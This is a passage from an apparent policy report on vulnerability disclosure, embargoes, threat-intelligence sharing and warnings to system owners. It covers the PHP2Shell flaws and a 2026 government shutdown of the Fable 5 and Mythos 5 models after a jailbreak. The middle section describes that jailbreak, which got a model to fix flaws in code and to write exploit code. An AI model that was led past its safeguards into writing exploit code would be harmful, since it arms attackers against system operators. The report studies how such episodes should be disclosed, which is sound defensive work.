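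Some experts therefore think people overestimated the threat. Lee's *PHP vulnerabilities* instead calls the episode the defenders' most significant victory of the AI-driven security era so far. The embargo gave PHP's maintainers time to write a fix before most attackers knew of the flaws, but the difficulty of the attack also helped keep the number of break-ins low. The inequality is too crude for this case because it treats a finding as simply right or wrong, while the PHP flaws were real but harder to exploit than the first warnings suggested.

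The count may also be too low. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* notes that one form of the attack reads passwords and keys from the server's memory without running any code, so investigators may find no trace of it. In one documented case, attackers broke into a firewall system on a network affiliated with the US government, decrypted a stored password and used it to explore the network's user directory.

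### Protecting first and publishing second

Chainguard's early release caused the sharpest argument. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised, but told Politico that attackers had already been exploiting the flaws, according to Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*. Others disputed that claim. Lorenc conceded that the amount of evidence needed to justify breaking an embargo was a "grey area". The PHP Foundation said Chainguard had acted unilaterally and disregarded weeks of joint work.

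Fastly had seen the scanning more than three hours before Chainguard published the fix, so Chainguard did not start it. But publishing it gave attackers six hours to compare the old and new code before PHP's own release. Lorenc had evidence of attempted attacks, and Amazon's later findings support that part of the claim, but nobody has shown that any attempt worked. PHP's team had said publicly that it might release early if attacks began, so Chainguard could have shown the team its evidence and asked for an earlier release. It told the team only after publishing.

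Akamai, which sells protection for websites, was more concerned about the race for publicity after the leak. Its *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* argues that a company which uses early access for marketing gains some attention but leaves everyone else's customers exposed for hours. Hackaday sums up the advice as "protect first, publish second". A security company should send its customers detection rules and temporary blocks, warn them privately, and hold its public article until the official advisory is out.

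Akamai accepts that a company confirmed the leak while withholding technical details, but criticises a researcher for publishing demonstration code before the fix. This distinction is reasonable because confirming a rumour helps attackers little, while demonstration code can save them days of work.

But protecting customers can reveal a flaw. Fastly's other *PHP2Shell* essay argues that when a large network starts blocking certain requests, attackers can test which ones get through and work out what the rule detects. This is a strong objection to early blocking while a flaw is secret, but a weaker one after a leak, when attackers are already searching and customers have no patch. Akamai and Fastly sell competing services, so each has a commercial reason to defend its own practice.

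Some researchers reject embargoes altogether. Hackaday reports that Cyberdione Labs published flaws in Tailscale, a program for building private networks, without following the usual disclosure process. The researchers argued that the systems were already vulnerable and that publicity would speed up the fixes. Their case was stronger than it would have been with PHP, because operators could tighten their access rules the same day and an attacker would generally need a compromised device inside the network first.

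Embargoes can also be unfair. In 2014 a few companies got early notice of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, and then advertised that they were safe while the makers of Linux systems were unprepared. Including more companies would be fairer but riskier. Long embargoes are especially likely to fail. One on the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws lasted six months and broke down six days before its planned end in 2018.

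AI strengthens the case for shorter embargoes, because other people are more likely to find the flaw while the maker prepares a fix. It also makes an accidental leak more harmful, because attackers need less time to turn the details into an exploit. The best response to both problems is probably to finish the fix sooner and agree in advance who can end the embargo and what evidence they need.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: what each side knew

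In June 2026 the US government responded to a jailbreak of Fable 5 found by Amazon's researchers with export controls, a far more disruptive measure than a warning. On 12 June the controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, three days after its release, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only trusted partners could use.

Officials describe a day of attempts to avoid this. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House on Thursday that users could get around Fable's safeguards. A person familiar with the discussions said Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a request for feedback. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then joined tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as officials pressed the company to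 withdraw the model voluntarily. The White House adviser David Sacks said Amodei had "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Reuters, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is mainly about the evidence for the order. The company says it received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday, in a letter that gave no specific details of the concern. It says the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and concluded that other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak.

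The two accounts are largely compatible. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick did give a reason in the letter, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. But that reason concerned who might use the models, and Anthropic's engineers needed to know how the jailbreak worked. If officials described it only by telephone, the company had little chance of fixing it within a day, and the real disagreement was over whether to withdraw the model in the meantime. It is still unclear when Anthropic first saw Amazon's report and who supplied it.

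Anthropic's first statement was also incomplete. In it, the company reported only that the technique had identified some minor, known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it acknowledged that the model had also written exploit code.

The inequality can show why officials might tell a developer at once but wait before forcing a model off the market. With *p* = 0.7, *h* = 10 and *d* = 14 as before, and *a* = 0 because officials can act without publishing the technique, the left side is 98. A private call to the developer might have a false-alarm cost, *F*, of only 2, which makes the right side 0.6. If *F* is 400 for shutting down a model with hundreds of millions of users, the right side is 120, and officials should gather more evidence first.

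An official could answer that *h* was higher, because a hostile intelligence service with an unrestricted Mythos-class model could do enormous damage. Doubling *h* to 20 raises the left side to 196 and justifies the shutdown. So the dispute depends on how much the jailbreak let an attacker do that existing tools did not, which the jailbreak severity scales are meant to measure. Testers can make a first estimate fairly quickly by giving the same task to other models.

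Each side had reason to distrust the other. Anthropic had recently assured the government that its safeguards were strong, and it stood to lose money and reputation from a shutdown. Officials had put the company on a security blacklist earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, which would make the reversal harder to explain. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) argues that such abrupt changes show the need for a more stable regulatory system.

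The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. That supports the company's side, but Anthropic is the only source for the testers' opinion. Anthropic had also strengthened its filter by then, so the government's decision doesn't show whether officials had decided the original jailbreak was harmless.

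### What Anthropic promised afterwards

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and to notify the appropriate officials. It also promised to share the new safeguards so the government could test them, to show officials its threat intelligence reports before publication, and to provide earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

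The company also announced a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. It would start adding temporary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity. Outside researchers could report possible hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

Advance access to threat reports should be useful because an agency can search for an attacker's internet addresses before the attacker learns of the investigation. But Anthropic did not say how far in advance it would send a report. It also did not set a deadline for notifying officials of a jailbreak or define "significant". There seems to be no public record of when officials received the September 2026 report.

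These promises mostly cover information that Anthropic gives the government, but in June Anthropic lacked information from the government. Officials would address this problem more directly by promising that, before ordering a shutdown, they will send the developer the prompts, the model's replies and the number of attempts. They could make an exception if attackers were already using the jailbreak.

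### One finding, several documents

A quick warning can come first and a fuller analysis later, as in the staged reports that NIS2 requires. PHP2Shell led to at least the following documents and corrections.

| Date | Publisher | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | PHP's security team | Advance notice: a critical fix is coming at a set time |
| 21 October | PHP's security team | Advisory: the affected versions and the fix |
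| 22 October | Sophos, a security firm | Correction: the successful attack it had reported was a failed attempt or a scan |
| 23 October | PHP's security team | Update: switch off one feature in certain unusual setups, because of a related flaw |
| 25 October | Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks | Correction: no confirmed link between PHP2Shell and an attack on European government bodies |
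| 26 October | CISA | Catalogue entry: attackers are exploiting both flaws |
| By 27 October | Amazon | Further advice: search logs back to at least 17 October |
| After the release | PHP Foundation | Review: why the maintainers took two years to fix a problem they had noticed |

Operators still needed the patch after the corrections, whether or not Sophos had seen a successful attack. The corrections mattered more to analysts counting victims and to officials deciding whom to blame. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* and Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026) reported the withdrawals by Sophos and Unit 42, but people who read the original claims may never see these reports. Publishers can reduce this problem by correcting the original page, dating each change and telling operators whether they need to do anything new.

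Amazon's advice meant that an operator who had installed the patch on 21 October and closed the case now had four more days of logs to search. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised clients to consider keeping logs from as far back as 1 August, because many systems delete them after about 30 days. An early advisory can ask operators to preserve evidence before anyone knows which dates matter.

In its review, the PHP Foundation attributes the delay since 2024 to a "structural failure" in how the project made decisions. It plans to allow majority votes and involve its leaders sooner in difficult cases. The team had also handled more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports since July. An operator could not have acted on these facts on 21 October, but other open-source projects can use them to avoid the same delay.

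A publisher can release the lessons about management straight away and still have good reason to withhold working attack code, because many servers may stay vulnerable for years. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of PHP installations online were running versions that no longer received regular support.

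## How operators, researchers and the public are kept informed

PHP's maintainers released their October fix to everyone at once, but a fix protects only the servers whose owners hear about it and install it. Large companies often hear first because they have staff who watch for warnings and contacts who pass them on. A small water utility may hear only after an attack. The delays below are approximate.

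| Group | What reaches it | Usual route | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large operators | Private notice of some flaws, paid lists of indicators, advisories | Vendors, ISACs, contacts at other companies | Sometimes a week before the public |
| Small operators | Advisories, and occasionally an email about their own machines | ISACs, IT contractors, hosting companies, the news | Days to months, or never |
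| Open-source maintainers | Bug reports, sometimes with a proposed fix | Public bug trackers and private security contacts | Usually before the public |
| Academic researchers | Published cases and reports, and some data under agreement | Public websites, or negotiation with a company | Weeks to years |
| Affected users and the public | Advice to change a password or token, and general news | Company notices and the press | Days to months |

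### Large operators and the feeds they buy

Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, shows how much of a head start some companies get. Google found it on 21 March and repaired its servers that day. Cloudflare learned of it on 31 March, a day before Google told OpenSSL's core team. Cisco and Juniper, whose network equipment many companies use, learned of it on 7 April, the same day as the public.

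Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues found in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that all but five of the 100 most visited websites had fixed the Heartbleed flaw within a day of its publication. Among the million most visited sites, 3% of those using encryption were still vulnerable almost two months later. Early notice does not explain the whole gap between the largest sites and the rest, since some big sites learned of the flaw when everyone else did and still patched it quickly.

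Large operators also buy *threat feeds*, regularly updated lists of indicators. Leading vendors charge about €300,000 to €500,000 a year, according to *Commercial threat intelligence*. Measurements suggest that even these buyers see only a small part of what attackers do.

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 free and paid feeds of suspicious internet addresses over nearly eight months. For most kinds of attack, including malware and spam, more than 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed. Bigger feeds were not consistently faster than smaller ones. Addresses used by popular websites also appeared in 21 of the feeds, so a company that automatically blocked every listed address could cut off legitimate services.

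Expensive feeds overlap just as little. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman and colleagues (2020) compared two leading vendors' indicators for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators overlapped. Those that appeared in both feeds reached the second about a month later on average, by which time an attacker may have abandoned the address.

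A low overlap implies low coverage if the vendors find indicators independently. In that case, the share of vendor A's indicators that vendor B also lists is an estimate of B's share of everything there is to find:

coverage of B ≈ |A ∩ B| / |A|.

An overlap of 2.5% to 4.0% would then mean that each vendor sees between one indicator in 40 and one in 25. But the vendors probably don't work independently. The formula underestimates their coverage if they watch different parts of the same campaigns because their customers are in different regions, and overestimates it if they copy from each other. Even if the true coverage were five times higher, each vendor would still miss at least 80% of the indicators.

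The buyers seemed less worried about this than the researchers. In 14 interviews, security professionals mostly valued paid intelligence for saving their analysts' time, and they judged it informally. Informal judgment is a sensible way to choose a supplier of readable reports, but it doesn't show buyers much about what the supplier misses. Jin, Kim and colleagues note in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* that few studies have examined how well shared data helps to stop attacks.

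Free, large-scale sharing does not automatically solve the coverage problem. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer community with more than 4,000 members that published a free list of malicious web domains. The volunteers mostly collected what the security industry already knew, and only 1.4% to 3.6% of the listed domains were related to COVID-19. Those few domains were more often new. Existing abuse-detection systems had already detected 25.1% of them when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4% of the whole list. A community for AI threats would probably add more by collecting jailbreaks or the account patterns of rogue agents than by publishing another list of phishing sites.

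### Small operators

A rural hospital or local utility can rarely afford a paid feed. It depends on free advisories, its ISAC and whoever looks after its computers, possibly a contractor with dozens of other clients. On 30 July 2026 CISA warned that attackers were taking over internet-connected industrial controllers at US water systems. The attackers changed passwords to lock out staff, and some communities had to boil their water. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency reported incidents in at least seven states, so the warning came too late for some utilities.

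Researchers can find industrial control equipment by scanning the internet, but they often can't find its owner. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* counts about 134,000 internet-exposed hosts running industrial control services, roughly 70% of them on consumer or mobile networks. For a controller on a mobile network, the public registration record often names only the telecom company. That company doesn't control the pump or valve the controller operates, and a researcher's message to it may never reach the utility. The utility's own security checks can also miss the controller's modem if a contractor installed it without recording it.

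### Do direct warnings work?

*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviews two ways to warn people about a flaw in a product: telling its maker (*disclosure*) and telling the owners of affected systems (*notification*). To test notification, researchers have scanned for vulnerable systems, warned some of the owners, and then scanned again to compare the warned owners with the rest.

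Durumeric and colleagues ran the best-known trial of emailed warnings three weeks after the publication of Heartbleed. They randomly divided the contacts for about 150,000 vulnerable servers into two groups and emailed one on 28 April 2014 and the other on 7 May. Eight days after the first emails, 39.5% of the warned contacts had fixed at least one server, compared with 26.8% of those not yet warned, a relative increase of 47%.

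Seventeen of the recipients answered a survey, and all had already known about Heartbleed and acted on it. Most often they had missed the servers on the list or did not control them. For these recipients, the useful part of the warning was the list of machines, which a public advisory could not have given them.

Two years later, *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested different messages and routes for warning people about less famous vulnerabilities. Detailed emails sent directly to network contacts worked best. After two weeks, contacts warned about exposed industrial controllers were three times as likely to have fixed at least one as contacts who got no warning. But no version of the message got more than 18% of recipients to act, and reminders a month later made no difference. Warnings also had no measurable effect on owners of servers that attackers were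 using to flood other networks with traffic, perhaps because those owners had already ignored earlier notices.

The trial also tested sending warnings through intermediaries, which was less effective. For one firewall problem, 9.8% of contacts who got a detailed email had acted within two days. The figure was 3.1% when the researchers sent the warning through national response teams, and 1.4% when they asked the US team, US-CERT, to pass it on. One national team said it had received nothing from US-CERT. A clearinghouse therefore needs to check that its warnings reach the final recipients.

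Intermediaries can do much better if somebody keeps working with them. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes a campaign to fix 381,965 web domains whose address records outsiders could change. The researchers discussed the problem with national response teams for six months, and the owners fixed 98% of the domains and nearly 54% of the servers that held their records. The gap suggests that a few servers held the records of many domains, so persuading a small number of administrators could fix many domains at once.

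Many warnings never reach anyone who can act on them. For *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites, but only 2,064 (5.8%) reached the right people. About 40% of owners who read a report fixed the problem. If all 2,064 recipients read theirs, that would mean roughly 830 fixes, or 2.3% of the reports sent. After a month, attackers could still exploit 74.5% of the vulnerable sites.

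A newer trial reached more owners, but most still did not act. *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (Hennig, Veit and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers notified the owners of 581 hacked German websites between April 2022 and November 2023 and left 205 others as a comparison. Attackers had altered the sites to redirect some visitors to fake pharmacies and other fraudulent pages. Warned owners took about 40 days on average to repair their sites, against 52 in the comparison group, but 58% had not done so after eight weeks and two emails. Whether the sender was a university, a hosting company or Germany's federal response team made no significant difference. Many of the 42 owners interviewed afterwards had overlooked the emails or taken them for spam. Assignment was not fully random, because the researchers always warned hospitals, schools and other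 sensitive sites.

Sometimes a warning reaches someone who cannot or will not fix the problem. Help Net Security's *Why vulnerability reports stall inside shared hosting companies* (2025) describes interviews with 24 hosting providers. Most knew about vulnerability notices and could be reached, but few notices led to fixes. A hosting company runs the server, but its customer usually runs the website, and many hosting companies don't make customers repair their sites. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), the study based on these interviews, suggests a shared database of contacts so that researchers can reach the person responsible.

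In earlier trials reviewed by Hennig and colleagues, more owners acted when a letter mentioned possible fines or when a provider quarantined the infected system. Quarantine would be dangerous at a hospital, though, because it could cut off a system that patients need.

### What carries over to AI

These trials are most relevant to organisations that run AI models on their own servers. *InferD* (2026) explains why so many of these servers are open to the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running models, accepts only local connections by default, but following its instructions for serving several users opens it to every network the machine is on. The control panel of Ray, which spreads AI work across many machines, has no login because its makers expect operators to put it behind a firewall. A researcher can find such a server and email its owner, as with Heartbleed, and will probably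 have the same trouble finding the right address.

A developer that hosts its model can fix a flaw for all users at once, so a warning needs to reach only that company. But researchers can't count on a response. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a privacy flaw and the effort to warn 28 language model providers about it, which began in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had put defences in place, other providers had declined to, and several had not answered despite repeated messages. There was no comparison group, and some providers may have had good reasons to consider the risk small.

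Jailbreaks also differ from the problems in the trials. Outsiders can test a public model for a jailbreak, but if a developer changes a filter, they can't tell whether a warning prompted the change.

System owners also have less time to patch now. The trials measured repairs over weeks, but attackers in 2026 sometimes exploit a flaw within days of its publication. In the Heartbleed trial, 20.6% of warned contacts had started patching after one day, compared with 10.8% of the others, so a direct warning can work quickly, but only for a minority. AI may help by finding the right contact for each system, as *Behind the Curtain* suggests. But it also makes it easy to send millions of warnings, and owners who already mistake real notices for spam may ignore even more of them.

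### Open-source maintainers

Volunteers who maintain open-source software usually hear of a flaw early because they have to write the fix, but they struggle with the number of reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their reward scheme for bug reports in January 2026, when fewer than 5% of submissions were confirmed vulnerabilities. By April the share had recovered to about 16%, and in October curl's maintainer described the problem as "high volume, high quality". Volunteers still have to spend time on each report, even when it is valid.

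*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 public bug reports from 101 projects, using AI models to classify them and people to check disagreements. The share of reports whose senders disclosed using AI, or were suspected of it by maintainers, rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Maintainers were more likely to confirm a report if its sender had used AI to reproduce the bug, but not if AI had only helped with the writing. They rejected 23.5% of AI-generated *reproducers*, the files or steps meant to trigger a bug, compared with 5.1% of other reproducers. The study can't show how maintainers handle the most dangerous flaws, because people normally report those in private.

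Liu and colleagues also tested their own advice to make each finding reproducible, check it and have a person answer questions about it. Maintainers confirmed 69.8% of the 53 AI-discovered bugs the team reported, compared with 25.5% of the reports in the main sample. The researchers are specialists and chose which bugs to report, so an ordinary user's reports would probably be confirmed less often.

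Companies that depend on open-source code could also send a tested fix with each report. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) proposes measuring such help by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time rather than by possible bugs found per dollar. The proposed measure is better because a company can cheaply produce thousands of findings that a volunteer then has to check.

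A vulnerability report may also need to go to more than one project, because many AI programs do similar jobs in similar ways and may contain similar flaws. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that searches other projects for variants of known flaws. The system found more than 20 vulnerabilities in 20 AI projects, and maintainers have acknowledged 11 of them. An attacker could search in the same way after reading a public advisory, so whoever coordinates a disclosure should look for related projects and warn them before publication.

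### Help for defenders with few staff

Two AI developers announced help for small defenders in the autumn of 2026. On 3 September the Center for Internet Security (2026), a US non-profit that runs the ISAC for state and local governments, announced a pilot with OpenAI. Organisations of different sizes are to use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses, check them and decide which to fix first. The partners promise to publish guidance and lessons. The announcement gives no number of participants, target or end date, and no results appear to have been published yet.

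Anthropic announced its own programme for critical infrastructure on 8 October. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that the programme will combine the company's models and engineers with the experience of security and industrial firms. One of these is Rockwell Automation, whose older controllers were among those attacked at water systems in July. Anthropic says it has offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states, though this does not show that any systems have been repaired. The programme will begin with a small group of providers to learn which methods work.

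Anthropic also offers free, regular scans to open-source projects that ask for them. Each report includes a demonstration of the flaw, an explanation and possible fixes. Reports arrive sooner than under the company's earlier approach but may contain mistakes. Some maintainers had asked to see everything the model found, including unreviewed findings. Because the service is optional, maintainers who have no time for the reports don't have to receive them, but someone else with a similar model could still find the flaws in their software.

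These programmes deal with a real shortage of staff and expertise. They are less likely to help a utility that doesn't know it has an exposed modem, because it can't ask for help with a device it doesn't know about. Both developers also stand to gain customers. The Center for Internet Security could produce much better evidence than success stories by comparing participants with similar organisations still waiting to join, counting the serious weaknesses each group fixed and the staff hours they needed.

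### Affected users and the public

Users of a website or an AI service usually can't install a patch themselves, but if they are told in time, they may be able to protect themselves by replacing a password or access token, as Hugging Face advised its users to do in July.

After Heartbleed, many people relied on the press. The news site Mashable listed the websites where readers should change their passwords. About half of the 100 most visited sites made a public statement or gave Mashable information.

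The advice was only safe to follow once a site had finished its repairs. The flaw could expose a site's private encryption key, so administrators needed to replace the key as well as install the patch. Only 10% of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates, which vouch for a site's key, within the next month. Of those that did, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection. A company that tells users it has fixed a flaw should therefore say whether it has replaced any secrets that may have leaked.

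The public mostly depends on what companies choose to publish about AI incidents. Users won't be able to learn from California's confidential incident reports or New York's planned anonymous totals whether an incident affected them.

### What academics can see

Researchers can freely study CVE records, public bug trackers, developers' threat reports and the cases in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. These sources are better for learning how attacks work than for counting them.

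Some researchers get more access through agreements with companies. Li, Dunn and colleagues persuaded Facebook to let them collect the data that members shared broadly on its private exchange, for a comparison of threat feeds. Other suppliers took part only on condition of anonymity. OpenAI set limits on what METR and Redwood Research could examine after the Hugging Face break-in. Research under such agreements can answer important questions, as long as the researchers state in the published study what the company left out.

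Outsiders can't repeat the Heartbleed trial for jailbreak warnings because company exchanges keep their reports private. An exchange could run such a trial itself. If it can't contact every developer on the same day, it could contact them in random order and compare how soon each one fixes the problem. It should not delay an urgent warning to run the trial.

Giving researchers more access increases the chance that attack details leak. Durumeric and colleagues examined network traffic and found no attempts to exploit Heartbleed before its publication, but found the first within 22 hours afterwards. But publication also prompted the biggest sites to patch within a day or two.

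Academics can publish a method without publishing everything an attacker needs. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes a tool that finds flaws in software for running language models. The researchers told the affected projects about the flaws and are withholding the exact inputs that trigger them until disclosure is complete. Where possible, they will give other scientists harmless test cases instead.

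Waiting for a repair before publishing works less well when a company refuses to fix a flaw, since the public could stay uninformed indefinitely. *Whisper Leak* was published after providers had been given about five months, although some had not acted. That was a reasonable compromise. Attackers learned about a weakness that still existed in some services, but users learned of the privacy risk and could decide what to type.
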